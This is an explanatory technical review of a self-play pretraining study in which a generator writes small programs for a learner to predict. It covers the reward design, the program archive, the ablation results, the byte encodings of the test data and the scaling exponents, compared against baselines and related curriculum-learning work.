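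**Imitation.** The last term treats rewarded programs as examples to copy. It makes the generator more likely to write each one, just as ordinary training does for a language model and its training text. Each program is weighted by its share of the total reward, $w_i=r_i/\sum_j r_j$. The term is useful because the advantage is relative, so without imitation a fairly good program would become less likely whenever the batch contained a much better one, and over many rounds the generator could stop producing it.

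For example, a batch of four programs with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 has a mean reward of 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.055. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.23.

| Program | Reward | Advantage before the KL penalty | Imitation weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.85 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.43 | 0.125 |
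| C | 0.1 | −0.43 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.6 | 1.71 | 0.75 |

Both terms make the generator more likely to write D, and neither makes it more likely to write A. The advantage makes it less likely to write B and C, while the imitation term makes it more likely to write them. Which effect is stronger depends on $\lambda$.

### The archive of programs to mutate

A good program can be hard for the generator to find from scratch but easy to reach by editing one it already has. Replacing the first symbol of `+[.++]` gives `,[.++]`, which starts from a random byte and so produces a family of sequences instead of just one. Both programs are equally rare under the prior, but the new one is one of a few hundred possible edits to `+[.++]`.

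Mutation relies on the assumption that exercises differing by a small edit should be about equally useful, which *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) states for ACCEL. This is only sometimes true of programs. For example, deleting the full stop from `+[.++]` leaves a loop that runs until the time limit and prints nothing.

If the researchers mutated only the programs with the highest rewards, most of the mutants would soon descend from a few similar parents. To avoid this, they use a variant of an algorithm called MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune designed it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) because ordinary search methods tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions. MAP-Elites divides the possible solutions into niches by features that the user chooses, and keeps the best solution found in each niche. In a search for fast robots, it would keep the fastest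 tall and heavy robot, the fastest tall and light one, and so on.

The self-play archive sorts programs by how deeply their loops nest while running and by their length. Nesting depth ranges from 0 to 8, with anything deeper counted as 8, and length falls into four classes with boundaries at 8, 16 and 32 symbols. Each combination of depth and length class is a niche, so there are at most 36. Each niche keeps the eight programs with the highest stored rewards, where Mouret and Clune keep one, so the archive holds at most 288 programs. A program needs a reward above zero to enter. To choose a parent, the algorithm first picks an occupied niche, each with equal probability. A niche with a single deeply nested program is therefore as likely to supply the parent as one with eight short loops.

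Unlike a robot's speed, which Mouret and Clune could store permanently, a program's usefulness depends on what the learner has already learned. The researchers therefore multiply every stored reward by 0.97 each round. A stored reward halves in about 23 rounds, and a program stored with a reward of 0.6 falls below a new one with 0.1 after 59 rounds. Without the decay, a program that was very useful at the start could keep its place for the rest of the run.

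### How a run can fail, and how it would show

As the generator moves on to new kinds of program, the learner may forget how to predict the old ones. Replay is meant to prevent this, and it also makes forgetting easy to detect. If the learner's error on replayed programs rises from round to round while its error on fresh ones falls, it is forgetting. The generator can forget too, in which case a family such as the Fibonacci sequences would disappear from its fresh programs.

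*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) still lists the loss of variety as an open problem for language models that set their own tasks. A loss of variety in self-play pretraining would show up as a rising KL distance from the prior, and as the learner's error falling on the pool while it stopped improving on natural data. Counting distinct programs is not a reliable check. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes generators of mathematics problems that keep varying the wording while the problems become more alike. The equivalent here would be programs that all begin with `+[.++]` and differ only in the symbols after it, which never run, so it is better to count distinct outputs.

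The archive has the same weakness, because neither of its features depends on what a program prints. A copy of `+[.++]` with 40 idle symbols at the end goes in a different niche from the original, so the archive can keep both. Mishra's remedy sorts the problems into 128 groups by meaning, keeps a count for each group that decays over time, and gives the generator a larger reward for problems from groups with low counts. Compared with five other methods, it produced the most accurate model on six of seven mathematics tests. Self-play pretraining uses its niches only to choose parents for mutation and gives no extra reward for rarity.

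If the archive held stale favourites, the same programs would stay in it for hundreds of rounds, and their mutants would keep getting much lower rewards than those stored for their parents.

Bad material in the pool can also ruin self-play. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found this with a language model that wrote Python programs and learned to predict their output. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output when run twice. Accuracy then rose from 14% to around 70%, whichever reward the researchers used. Without the filter, it fell below 1%, even when the reward checked the model's answers against the true output, because programs with unpredictable output filled the pool. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language where every program has one definite output, the runs that checked answers against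 the true output stayed near their starting accuracy without any filter.

The machine in the self-play study resembles that tiny language, and the learner always trains on what the program actually printed. But `+[>,.<]` can still fill a sequence with noise because of its comma. Pu and colleagues' filter would remove this program, but it would also remove the Fibonacci program, whose output changes with its starting byte. The self-play researchers use no such filter and rely on the reward to make noisy programs rare.

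### Which parts the researchers tested

The researchers tested the reward in detail but not the other parts of the loop. They compared several versions of the reward on models with one million weights, usually with four runs of each. They also tried removing the generator and training the learner on random programs, which gave an error on web text of 7.75 bits per byte, against 5.34 with the full method. That is good evidence for the loop as a whole, but they never removed replay, mutation, the archive, the KL penalty, the normalization, the importance ratio or the imitation term individually, so the study doesn't show how much each one contributes.

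One of the reward tests suggests that these parts matter. The researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs in the pool, so that a program's reward was unrelated to its output, and left the rest of the loop unchanged. The error on web text was 5.96, so about three quarters of the improvement over random programs remained even though the generator had no information about which programs were useful. Something else in the loop must account for it, but these experiments don't show which part.

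## Deciding which exercises to reward

The researchers had to decide what the generator's reward should measure. The obvious choice is difficulty, since the learner presumably still has something to learn from a program whose output it predicts badly, and training it on another copy of a program it already predicts well would waste computing power.

### Why difficulty fails

An exercise's difficulty is the learner's prediction error on it. If the generator were rewarded for difficulty, its reward for a program such as `+[.++]`, which prints the odd numbers, would rightly fall once the learner had picked up the rule. But `+[>,.<]` prints random bytes, on which the learner's error was about 8 bits per byte in both the first and last rounds. A generator trained on this reward would increasingly produce programs that print noise, which can only teach the learner to spread its probabilities evenly.

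Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding difficulty, but rejected the idea because random bytes can make any program's output harder to predict without making the program more useful. Rewarding medium difficulty doesn't solve this, because the generator could reach any target by adjusting the amount of noise. If a program prints a regular sequence with a random byte in every fourth place, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 8/4 = 2 bits per byte. With a random byte in every eighth place, the average loss is 1 bit per byte.

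The idea came from self-play with language models, in which one model writes a problem and another attempts it several times. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the usual reward as $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, for problems that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 7/8 and a problem solved seven times earns 1/8. The idea is better protected in this setting because impossible problems, the nearest equivalent of noise, earn nothing. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which a language model sets itself programming tasks, used a reward of this kind.

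In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that this protection eventually fails in a long training run. They worked on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They trained one copy of a model with 7 billion weights to write practice theorems and another to prove them, aiming to solve 3,323 fixed target problems. A practice theorem received no reward if all eight attempts to prove it failed or if it was among the easiest 30% in its batch.

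With this reward alone, the practice theorems degenerated after about four million model outputs. More than 80% of them had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the target problems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver had more usable practice material than under the researchers' full method, but it solved fewer of the targets.

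To fix this, the researchers added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each practice theorem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved target. The reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. This kept the theorems at a normal length and raised the projected share of targets the solver would eventually solve from 65.5% to 67.1%. The gain is small, and both figures come from extrapolated curves. The researchers treat differences below 1.1% with caution. Even the flawed reward, without the Guide, worked better than leaving the problem-writer untrained, because the solver soon learned all it could from a fixed problem-writer.

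A Guide is no use in self-play from random weights because it has to be a model that can already tell a clean theorem from a messy one. Bailey and colleagues also wrote its instructions after reading generated problems for flaws.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also reports poor results from rewards based on success rates, for a model that writes its own optimization problems. A reward based on the problem's structure did better on all six benchmarks, scoring 58.6% against 29.7% on one. However, the two versions used different training algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

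### Rewarding improvement

The idea of rewarding improvement rather than difficulty is about 35 years old. Schmidhuber (2008) recounts its origin in *Driven by Compression Progress*. In 1990 he built curious agents whose reward was the error of their own predictions, on the assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. In a world with any randomness, such an agent keeps returning to the noise, where its error stays high. The 1991 version therefore rewarded improvement in the predictions instead.

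Schmidhuber illustrates the difference with two kinds of boring data. Darkness is perfectly predictable and white noise is perfectly unpredictable, so an agent watching either one stops improving its predictions and gets no reward. The agent is rewarded for data with a regularity that it has not yet learned but can learn. The reward fades as the agent learns that regularity, which is why a song becomes dull after ten hearings.

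The 1991 system needed an estimate of future improvement, so Schmidhuber added a model that learned to predict how the predictor's weights would change. Noise gave the predictor wildly varying targets, but their net effect on its weights was almost zero in the long run. The reward in the self-play study depends on nearly the same observation.

In *POWERPLAY* (2011), Schmidhuber proposed a stricter rule. The system searches for a new task together with a change to its problem solver, and it accepts the pair only if the old solver fails at the task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do every earlier task. It first tries the pairs that are quickest to find and check, so it tends to add the simplest task it cannot yet do. Checking all the earlier tasks can take most of the computing time. Self-play pretraining has no such check and relies on replay to retain old skills.

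Researchers who want to reward improvement still have to measure it. The direct way is to let the model train on a sequence and see how far its error on that sequence falls. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, showed that this measure favours noise after all. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on one random sequence from a task. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the average fall in error on the sequence just used is proportional to

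$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2=\|\mathbb{E}\,g\|^2+\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The first term on the right is progress on the task as a whole. The second comes from features peculiar to that one sequence. If a task consists of random bytes and the model already gives all 256 values equal probability, the first term is zero, but the second isn't, because the model can still memorise a little of the noise in the sequence.

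Graves and colleagues compared several measures on small networks, with an algorithm choosing which task to train on next. Despite the bias, the measured fall in error was the most consistent signal for ordinarily trained networks. A version that needed less computation, based on the squared length of the gradient, did much worse than choosing tasks at random in one experiment with 169 variants of a copying task. Random choice did surprisingly well throughout.

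*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) argues against using learning progress to choose tasks. Its algorithm chooses them by how well the learner has mastered them, and it did significantly better than algorithms that choose the tasks on which performance is changing fastest. But it needs more information about how the tasks are structured, which nobody can supply for billions of possible programs.

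### The reward in the self-play study

Cowsik and colleagues look at how the learner's weights have moved over a long stretch of training and ask whether a program's output would push them along the same line. In round $e$, the comparison point is the learner as it was in round $e/2$, rounded down. If $y$ is the program's output, the reward is

$$r(y)=\bigl|\,\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_{\text{now}}),\;P\odot(\theta_{\text{half}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\rangle\,\bigr| .$$

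The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The first list is the gradient of the learner's error on $y$. The second is the difference between the old weights and the present ones, with each entry multiplied by a scaling factor in $P$.

Suppose the learner has only two weights and all the scaling factors are 1. Since the halfway point, the first weight has fallen by 0.6 and the second has not changed, so $\theta_{\text{half}}-\theta_{\text{now}}=(0.6,\,0)$.

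| Program's output | Gradient | Inner product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly learned | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mastered | (0.01, 0) | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Noise | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted worse than before | (−0.5, 0) | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The partly learned program gets the highest reward because its error would keep falling if the first weight kept falling. The mastered program has almost no gradient. The noise has the largest gradient, but that gradient is for a weight that has played no part in the learner's progress. If the reward were the squared length of the gradient, the noise would get 0.81 and the partly learned program 0.25.

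With real models, the reward for noise is not exactly zero. In a space of a million dimensions, though, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, with a typical overlap of about one part in a thousand. For a noise gradient of length 0.9 in a random direction, the reward would be about 0.0005 for the same movement of 0.6. Real gradients are not that random, so this only roughly explains why long-run movement filters out noise.

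Without the scaling and the absolute value, the inner product is a straight-line estimate of how much the error on $y$ has fallen since the halfway point. This estimate is more useful than the more obvious method, running the old learner on $y$ and comparing the two errors directly, because the direct comparison can reward programs the learner has already mastered. If the error on the odd numbers was 3 bits at the halfway point and is 0.01 now, the direct comparison gives 2.99, a large reward for a program the learner has nothing more to learn from. The estimate uses only the present slope, which is nearly flat once a program is mastered, so the reward disappears.

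The comparison point moves as training goes on. Round 100 is compared with round 50, and round 4,000 with round 2,000. Averaging over a longer stretch makes the reward steadier, and the learner's early mistakes eventually drop out of the average.

This reward may fail to encourage programs with new kinds of patterns. Such a program may need weights that have hardly moved, in which case it earns as little as noise does. Programs similar to those that recently moved the weights keep earning more until the learner has mastered them. A new pattern can still start to move the weights by chance, because the learner trains on the whole pool.

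### Rewarding programs that undo progress

The last row of the table conflicts with the researchers' explanation that the reward is high only for programs that push the learner in the direction of its recent progress. Because the reward uses the absolute value of the inner product, a program that pushes in exactly the opposite direction gets the same reward. A negative inner product means that, by the straight-line estimate, the learner now predicts the program's output worse than it did at the halfway point.

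Rewarding such programs makes sense because the absolute value may bring back ones that the learner has begun to forget, although Cowsik and colleagues don't give this reason. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) trained networks on tasks such as adding numbers of up to nine digits and let a second algorithm choose what to practise. They argued that a falling score means the network is forgetting a task and should return to it. Almost all of their algorithms improved when they chose tasks by the absolute size of the change in score, up or down.

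It may also bring back programs that the learner should get worse at predicting. For example, to learn to predict other sequences, a learner has to stop expecting every sequence to end in zeros, which makes it slightly worse at predicting those that do.

The researchers also say they chose this reward after trying several others at small scale. Their intuition may therefore be partly an explanation after the fact, which makes the comparisons between rewards more important.

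### Scaling by the optimizer

The factors in $P$ come from AdamW, the algorithm that turns the learner's gradients into steps. AdamW divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, so that weights with consistently small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. Including these factors bases the reward on how AdamW would change the learner, rather than on how plain gradient descent would.

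This scaling can change which program earns the higher reward. For example, if the movement is (0.6, 0.01), a program with gradient (0.5, 0) earns 0.3 without scaling, and one with gradient (0, 0.5) earns 0.005. If the second weight's gradients are usually a hundredth the size of the first's, its factor is 100 times as large, and the rewards become 0.3 and 0.5.

Cowsik and colleagues say that the scaling was important, but their published comparisons include no run that removes only the scaling. For support they cite *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* by Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), who also reward a generator for the effect of its texts on another model. Thrush and colleagues train the second model on the generated texts and measure a property of the trained model. Each text's reward is the calculated change in that measurement if the text had counted slightly more in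 training.

The method is precise. In one experiment, the generator paraphrased English Wikipedia articles, and the researchers rewarded paraphrases that would lower the second model's error on German text. The generator learned to write in German, although the prompt did not mention translation. In another experiment, training on the generator's ordinary-looking paraphrases left a scannable QR code in the second model's weights. Both experiments worked when the calculation used Adam, a close relative of AdamW, but failed with plain gradient descent, even when the calculation covered only a single training step.

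For one plain gradient step, Thrush and colleagues' reward reduces to the inner product of the text's gradient and the target's gradient. The self-play reward has the same form, but uses the learner's own recent movement in place of the target's gradient, so self-play doesn't need German text or any other natural data as a target. *CompassPlay*, which covers programming and formal proofs, likewise rewards the problem-writer based on the direction in which a task moves the solver.

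The second list in the inner product is the same for every program, so the researchers only need to know how each program's error changes along that one direction. A technique called forward-mode automatic differentiation computes this number directly, without working out the full gradient. This avoids storing a separate gradient for each of 1,024 programs, which would take 25 billion numbers with the largest learner.

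### How other rewards compared

Cowsik and colleagues tested the reward by changing it in six ways and training learners with one million weights. "Signed" drops the absolute value. "Shuffled" assigns the rewards to the wrong programs in the same pool. "One step" uses a lookback of one round instead of half the run. "Loss change" uses the measured fall in error from an update. "Negated" reverses the reward's sign, and "uniform" removes the generator and draws programs at random. Each figure is the error, in bits per byte, of the averaged predictions of four runs on 256 test sequences.

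| Test data | Full reward | Signed | Shuffled | One step | Loss change | Uniform | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.06 | 5.96 | 6.39 | 7.40 | 7.75 | 10.62 |
| Formal proofs | 3.38 | 3.47 | 4.39 | 4.34 | 6.46 | 7.39 | 10.52 |
| C code | 4.16 | 4.10 | 4.79 | 4.95 | 6.37 | 7.92 | 10.60 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 3.22 | 3.57 | 3.02 | 8.37 |
| Arithmetic sequences | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.92 | 7.94 | 10.64 |
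| Sound, 8-bit | 2.27 | 2.45 | 2.91 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.93 | 7.67 |
| Sound, 16-bit | 5.02 | 5.24 | 5.79 | 5.97 | 6.32 | 6.08 | 9.02 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 2.21 | 3.26 | 3.35 | 4.14 | 7.09 | 11.00 |
| Images | 5.96 | 6.14 | 7.14 | 7.22 | 7.59 | 7.83 | 10.59 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.05 | 8.02 | 8.29 | 8.61 | 8.02 | 10.57 |

The learner trained with the full reward has the lowest error on seven of the nine kinds of data that contain any pattern. Its error on random bytes stays close to 8, the best possible score, so it has not started to predict patterns in noise. The evidence for the researchers' more specific conclusions is weaker.

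Taking the absolute value helps most clearly with arithmetic sequences, sound, images and DNA. The signed version does better on web text, by 0.28 bits, and on C code, by 0.06, and the two are practically level on melodies. The researchers conclude that the signed version does worse and that the absolute value is therefore useful, but someone who cared only about text would have reason to choose the signed version. The table gives one combined figure for four runs, without the spread between them, so it's hard to say which of these gaps would appear again if the runs were repeated.

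**Shuffled rewards.** Shuffling the rewards raised the error on all nine kinds of patterned data, which the researchers take as proof that the right programs have to get the rewards. Even so, about three quarters of the gain over uniform programs remained on text, 83% on C code and 93% on arithmetic sequences, but only 37% on images and 27% on 16-bit sound. The paper does not explain why shuffled rewards help at all, or why they help so unevenly.

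The archive of programs used for mutation is one possible explanation. The parent programs are spread evenly over lengths and loop depths, so mutating them should produce far more long programs with nested loops than random draws do. The imitation term would then make the generator more likely to write such programs, even when the rewards are meaningless. If so, general practice with loops would account for much of the gain on text and code, and accurate rewards would matter more for sound and images. Repeating the shuffled run without mutation would test this.

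The one-step window and the measured loss change both did worse than the full reward everywhere. They also did worse than shuffled rewards, except on formal proofs, where the one-step window was slightly ahead. This was partly because many of the runs broke down. On text, two of the four one-step runs scored 6.4 and 6.5, while the other two ended at 10.6 and 11.1, worse than blind guessing. The researchers left out one loss-change run that stopped early, and the other three scored 7.0, 9.8 and 12.3.

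The breakdowns do not explain the whole gap, because even the healthy runs were well short of 5.34. Four healthy runs combined would probably have scored somewhat better, though. The long window therefore seems to matter, if only because it keeps training stable. Similarly, Thrush and colleagues got steadier and, on the whole, slightly better results when their calculation covered 96 training steps instead of one.

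Cowsik and colleagues also conclude that a gradient-based estimate is more informative than a measured change in error, because the one-step window beat the loss change. That comparison rests on two healthy runs with one reward and one with the other. The two rewards also differ in other ways, since the one-step version keeps the AdamW scaling and the absolute value, and the loss change, as the paper defines it, has neither.

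The result also seems to be the opposite of what Graves and colleagues found, since measured change was their most reliable signal. A difference in training could explain this. Their network took each step on a batch from a single task, so any fall in error was due to that task. The self-play learner takes each step on more than a thousand programs, so the change in its error on one of them mostly reflects what it learned from the others. The fairest comparison would use measured change over the long window, which nobody has tried yet.

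Negating the reward produced learners worse than untrained ones on nearly everything, with 10.62 bits on text. A likely reason is that the generator wrote trivial programs, such as ones that print only zeros, and the learner became confident that real data would be just as repetitive. The researchers take this as evidence that the reward separates better programs from worse ones in general. The result does suggest that programs with the lowest rewards make poor training data, but the test changes more than the sign. The negated reward is never positive, so by the paper's formulas no program could enter the archive or count in the imitation term, and these runs had no mutation or imitation. A cleaner test would reward each program for how far its original reward fell below the highest in its batch, which would reverse the ranking and leave the rest of the loop running.

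## Testing the learner on real text, images, sound, music, DNA and code

In the zero-shot tests, the trained learner receives every file as a sequence of bytes. The conversion into bytes largely determines what there is to predict, and it also determines how well a very crude predictor can do. Some of the scores in the previous section look less impressive when compared with what such a predictor can achieve.

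### Turning each kind of data into bytes

The web text comes from DCLM, a filtered collection of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers sampled all ten parts of the collection and kept only the text of each page. They stored it in UTF-8, the usual encoding, in which an ordinary English character takes one byte, then joined the pages end to end and cut the result into fixed-length windows.

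The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers discarded the labels and kept the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, which makes 3,072 bytes per picture. They tried two ways of arranging each picture into a single row of bytes. The planar encoding lists all the red values, then all the green, then all the blue, while the interleaved encoding keeps the three values of each pixel together. A byte is often close to the value of the same colour one pixel to the left, which is usually the previous byte in the planar encoding and three bytes back in the interleaved one.

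For sound, the researchers used 4,890 one-second recordings from the test set of Speech Commands, mostly of single spoken words. The original files store the air pressure at each moment as a whole number $s$ between −32,768 and 32,767. The researchers reduced it to one byte:

$$\text{byte}=\left\lfloor\frac{s+32768}{256}\right\rfloor .$$

Silence is stored as the byte 128, and a small movement of the air changes the byte slightly. At 16,000 samples a second, 255 bytes cover 16 thousandths of a second, much less than a syllable. The learner can therefore pick up how a sound wave moves from one instant to the next, but not which word somebody is saying. The researchers also made versions at 8,000 and 4,000 samples a second, where 255 bytes cover two and four times as much time but the high frequencies are missing.

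Written music is far more compact. The researchers took 40 famous classical pieces from the Mutopia Project, a volunteer library of public-domain scores, and wrote each melody with one byte per sixteenth note. The values 0 to 127 start a note of that pitch, 128 holds the previous note, 129 is a rest and 130 ends the piece. The opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, three short Gs and a long E flat, would become 67, 128, 67, 128, 67, 128, 63 and then seven 128s. At this rate, 255 bytes hold almost 64 quarter notes, enough for several phrases. Chords are lost because each byte can represent only one note.

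The DNA file comes from *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test in which language models try to write the shortest program that reproduces a given sequence. The file contains the human reference genome, a composite sequence that geneticists use as a shared standard. It has eight symbols instead of four because lower-case letters mark repetitive or otherwise simple stretches. The Tel Aviv researchers used the first 33.5 million symbols.

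The last two sources are formal mathematics and C code. The mathematics comes from the main database of Metamath, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The researchers removed the explanatory comments and kept the formulas, the labels and the proofs, which Metamath stores as compact strings of characters. The learner only has to continue this text, not find or check a proof. The C code is a single file of 1.17 million bytes from a data compression contest. It still contains its comments and copyright notices, so part of the code test is in English.

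The researchers cut the DNA, the proofs and the C code into windows of 255 bytes at arbitrary points. Windows this short are hard for any method that starts from nothing, because much of the window has passed before it is clear which bytes are common. Yoran and colleagues' figures for gzip, a widely used compression program that replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, illustrate this. On one million bytes of 8-bit speech, gzip reduced the data to 40% of its size, or 3.2 bits per byte. When they cut the speech into pieces of 128 bytes, gzip reduced it only to 62%, or 5.0 bits per byte, and with pieces of 16 bytes it barely shrank the data. A comparison between the learner and a compressor therefore has to use pieces of similar length.

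### From training runs to a scaling curve

The researchers trained learners of several sizes and measured each one's error on the natural data at many points during training. Each run gives a falling curve when error is plotted against computing power. A small learner uses little computing power per step, so its error falls early and then levels off. A larger learner's curve starts further along the axis and eventually drops below the smaller one's. For every amount of computing power, the researchers took the lowest error that any size had reached. They fitted the formula $L(C)=A\,C^{-b}+E$ to this lower edge of the curves, called the frontier. Fitting a single run would mostly show how one model runs out of capacity, rather than how low the error can get with a given amount of computing power.

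They also repeated runs from different random starting points and averaged the learners' predictions, which reduces the error. Suppose one learner gives the correct byte a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 1/8. Their separate errors are 1 bit and 3 bits, an average of 2, but the averaged probability of 5/16 gives an error of only 1.68 bits. Because of the shape of the logarithm, the error of the averaged prediction can never be higher than the average of the separate errors. The published errors are for predictions averaged over a few learners, so a single learner would usually do somewhat worse.

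For web text, the fitted exponent is 0.123. Ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error, the part above the floor $E$, by

$$10^{-0.123}\approx 0.75,$$

so about 25% of it disappears. Halving the reducible error takes $2^{1/0.123}$, or about 280 times the computing power. If the error were 5 bits and the floor 3, ten times the computing power would bring the error down to about 4.5 bits, and 280 times would bring it down to 4.

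The same fit estimates both the exponent and the floor, and a small change in the measurements can shift both. In an invented example, three errors of 5.0, 4.5 and 4.1 bits are each measured with ten times the computing power of the one before. The formula fits them exactly with a floor of 2.5 bits and an exponent of 0.097. If the last error is 4.15 bits instead, the floor rises to 3.3 and the exponent to 0.155. Real fits use more points and are steadier, but a higher exponent may still only mean that the curve is flattening out sooner.

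### The exponents beside those for natural data

The researchers compared their exponents with published ones from models trained on natural data of the same general kind. The last column below shows the share of the reducible error that a tenfold increase in computing power removes in self-play.

| Test data | Self-play exponent | Published exponents | Removed by ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
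| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 | 25% |
| Images, interleaved | 0.066 | 0.065 to 0.10 | 14% |
| Images, other encoding | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 | 28% |
| Sound, 16-bit | 0.141 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 28% |
| Sound, 8-bit | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 45% |
| Melodies | 0.249 | none found | 44% |
| Metamath proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 | 26% |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 63% |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 | 23% |
| Python code | 0.113 | – | 23% |

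Several of the published values are the self-play researchers' own conversions. The earlier studies had fitted the error against the number of weights $N$ and the amount of data $D$ separately, with exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to $N\times D$. A developer who divides a budget well increases both so that the two parts of the error shrink at the same rate, which means that $N^{-\alpha}$ stays in proportion to $D^{-\beta}$. The exponent for computing power is then

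$$b=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, it would be 0.12.

The researchers call the two sets of exponents broadly similar, with those for self-play slightly higher. That is a fair description of the results for text, images and 16-bit sound, but self-play has the lower exponent on proofs and C code, and on DNA the two exponents aren't similar at all. The curves also have different floors. A self-play learner can't learn how English words are spelled, as a model trained on English can, so its floor for text must be higher, which leaves less error above the floor to remove. The same increase in computing power can therefore reduce the error by very different numbers of bits on two curves with the same exponent.

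The researchers encoded the same images in two ways to see whether the order of the bytes mattered, and they report no appreciable effect. But one encoding's exponent is more than twice the other's. Taken literally, halving the reducible error would take about 120 times the computing power with one encoding and 36,000 times with the other. Both results can be true if "no appreciable effect" refers to the errors themselves, because two error curves can be close over the measured range even when the fit gives one a higher floor and a steeper fall. If so, the image exponents are too uncertain to compare with anything, and the other exponents may have similar problems. The researchers list no margins of error beside the exponents.

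### Self-play against random programs and random grammars

Training on any structured data might produce a falling curve, so the curve alone doesn't show that the generator is useful. The researchers therefore ran the same tests on learners trained on programs drawn at random from the universal prior and on learners trained on random grammars.

Learners trained on random programs improve far more slowly with added computing power than those trained with the other method. The choice of programming language can't explain the gap, because both methods draw on the same programs and differ only in how likely they are to pick each one. On web text and C code, small learners trained on random programs do barely better than chance.

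Yoran and colleagues had already found that training on random programs can transfer badly to real data. They designed a small language for building sequences and trained a model with 8 billion weights on a million random programs and their outputs. Given a new sequence from the same source, the model wrote a program that reproduced it 92.5% of the time. For real sequences of text, sound and DNA, the success rate was 0.1% at best. Their test is much harsher than scoring next-byte prediction in bits per byte, though. A program that gets one byte in 128 wrong counts as a failure, while bits per byte improves with any small increase in the probability assigned to the correct byte.

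The grammars are a stronger baseline. They do better than self-play on text and code but clearly worse on images, music, sound and speech. They would be the better choice for someone who only wanted a better start on text.

The researchers explain the split by how specialised grammars are, but there may also be a more specific reason. In a grammar, bytes are only labels, and 128 is no more like 129 than it is like 3. In a recording or a photograph, a byte of 128 usually has a neighbour close to 128. To use that pattern, a learner needs to know which numbers are near each other, and programs that keep adding to or subtracting from a cell are good practice for this. One could test the explanation by randomly renumbering the bytes in each recording, using the same renumbering throughout a file. This would preserve every repetition but make the closeness of two numbers meaningless. If the explanation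 is right, self-play should then lose most of its lead on sound.

### How good the predictions are

An exponent measures how fast a learner improves, not how well it performs. The study's only table of errors covers the learners with one million weights, and results for the larger ones appear in graphs. After training with the full reward, the small learner scored 5.34 bits per byte on web text.

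The fitted exponent gives a rough estimate of the largest learner's score. The largest learner has about 24 times as many weights as the small one, so training it on the same amount of data takes about 24 times the computing power. If the small learner lies on the fitted curve, the largest would have about 67% of the small learner's reducible error. It would then score about 3.6 bits if the floor were zero, and about 4.6 if the floor were 3.

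To judge such numbers, it helps to have a predictor that does nothing but count. After $n$ bytes of a window, of which $n_x$ were equal to $x$, it gives $x$ the probability

$$p(x)=\frac{n_x+1/256}{n+1}.$$

This predictor needs no training. It gives all 256 values the same probability on the first byte, then favors values that have been common so far. In a 255-character passage with typical English letter frequencies, it scores roughly 5.2 bits per byte. In a window of 4,095 characters, it scores about 4.7, because the extra bits needed when each character first appears are spread over more text. A predictor that started with a table of English character frequencies would score around 4.5.

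So the small learner's 5.34 on web text is no better than counting. The learner still learned something from artificial data, since it had to pick up counting from program outputs and apply it to bytes that may never have appeared together in training. But counting doesn't show any understanding of how text is organised. The largest learner probably does better than the counter, at least in short windows.

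Bloem used a stronger simple baseline, a Markov model. Bloem tried versions from order 0, which counts how often each character occurs, to order 5, which counts what has followed each run of five characters, and kept whichever did best. Running this baseline on the self-play study's own windows would give a much more informative comparison than blind guessing.

Compressors and language models do far better on text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested both on Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and 8-bit speech, using a gigabyte of each. On Wikipedia, gzip scored 2.6 bits per byte on the whole file and 3.85 when they cut the text into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, scored 0.71 on the same pieces. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested Qwen3 models on news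 articles published a year after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised them. The smallest model, with 600 million weights, scored 0.80 bits and one with 14 billion scored 0.60, against 3.03 for gzip.

At 5.34 bits per byte, a file shrinks to two thirds of its size, and at 0.60 to less than a thirteenth. More self-play would not close that gap. With a scaling exponent of 0.123, getting from 5.34 to 0.60 would take more than 50 million times the computing power, even if the figure could keep falling toward zero, which it can't for a learner that never sees an English word in training.

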